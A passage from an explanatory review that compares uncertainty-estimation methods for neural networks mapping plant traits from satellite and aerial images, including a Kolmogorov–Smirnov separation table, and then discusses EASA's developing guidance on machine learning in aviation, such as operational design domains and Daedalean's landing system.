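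The distance method's scores of 0.44 to 0.53 are therefore close to what correct bounds would get. Cherif and colleagues multiplied the ensemble's standard deviations by 1.96 to make them comparable, and the ensemble scored between 0.12 and 0.65. A score of 0.12 means that the supposed 95% bound was close to the root-mean-square error and would contain only about two thirds of Gaussian errors, so this lower score does not indicate a better bound. Monte Carlo dropout scored between 13.1 and 20.8, so its uncertainties were far too small.

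### Unfamiliar pixels in two plant maps

Cherif and colleagues then applied the methods to two images that contained water, shadows and other surfaces absent from training. One was a satellite image of an area near Leipzig with 30-metre pixels, and the other was an aerial image of a lake and forest in the United States with 1-metre pixels. They measured how well uncertainty separated vegetation from everything else, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

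$$D=\max_u\big|F_{\text{vegetation}}(u)-F_{\text{other}}(u)\big| .$$

Here $F(u)$ is the share of pixels with uncertainty of at most $u$. A value of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. The table gives averages over the six traits.

| Method | Satellite image | Aerial image |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to training data | 0.648 | 0.795 |
| Ensemble of mean-and-variance networks | 0.475 | 0.470 |
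| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.337 | 0.465 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.212 | 0.328 |

The distance method separated unfamiliar pixels best in both images, but this result does not measure error. Cherif and colleagues had no reference values for those pixels, and for most traits no true value could exist. Open water, for example, has no leaves and so no leaf nitrogen content. Pixels that mix trees with roads or buildings would be a better test, because field workers could measure the trees.

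The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance also doesn't show which group has the higher uncertainty. In the satellite image, the distance method gave lower uncertainty to water, shadows and clouds than to vegetation when predicting leaf area index, the area of leaves per area of ground. This counted as a success because the two groups were still well separated. The reversal would have been visible in a score such as AUROC, which is high only when unfamiliar inputs get higher uncertainty.

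The reversal came from a real pattern in the training errors. Once a canopy is dense, extra leaves barely change its spectrum, so the network underestimates the leaf area of dense vegetation. Spectra of dense vegetation resemble one another and are close to the training data, while those of sparse vegetation vary more because soil and other backgrounds show through. The quantile regression therefore learned that larger distances mean smaller errors, and extended this pattern to lakes and clouds. A check against training data density would favour low uncertainty in dense vegetation, where the network has large errors.

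### What safety guidance asks for

In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, lists challenges that include handling the sources of uncertainty specific to machine learning and ensuring that training and verification data are correct, complete and representative. EASA says that the paper is not yet definitive or detailed guidance, but that companies can use it to prepare for approval.

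EASA's *CoDANN II*, a report written with the company Daedalean, has separate sections on out-of-distribution inputs and on estimating and validating uncertainty. That separation makes sense because OCCUQ's density method detected corrupted scenes much better than an ensemble did but was no better calibrated.

Whether data are complete depends on the conditions a system is supposed to handle, which EASA calls the operational design domain. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, explains that developers should use this domain to manage their data, but that EASA does not specify a format or method for defining it. The definition also affects density checks because it helps determine the second density in the ratio that Le Lan and Dinh recommend.

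Daedalean's own landing system, one of the concept paper's examples, has a narrow domain. According to the aviation news outlet AIN (2024), it guides aircraft to hard-surface runways in daytime and good visibility, and outputs uncertainty and validity flags along with the aircraft's position. Its training data can be complete without night images, but the system or the pilot still has to recognize when conditions are outside the domain. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns a similar ability in road vehicles.

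Valentin and colleagues present a single calibration curve, but they acknowledge that full compliance would require testing both the calibration and the integrity monitor across diverse operating conditions, including on real-world images.

EASA is still developing its requirements. In November 2025, it began a three-month consultation on its first proposed AI rules for aviation, as AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reports. EASA wrote the proposal's detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA (2026) has also proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which covers more advanced automation, including operations with no human user present. It accepted comments until 12 August 2026.
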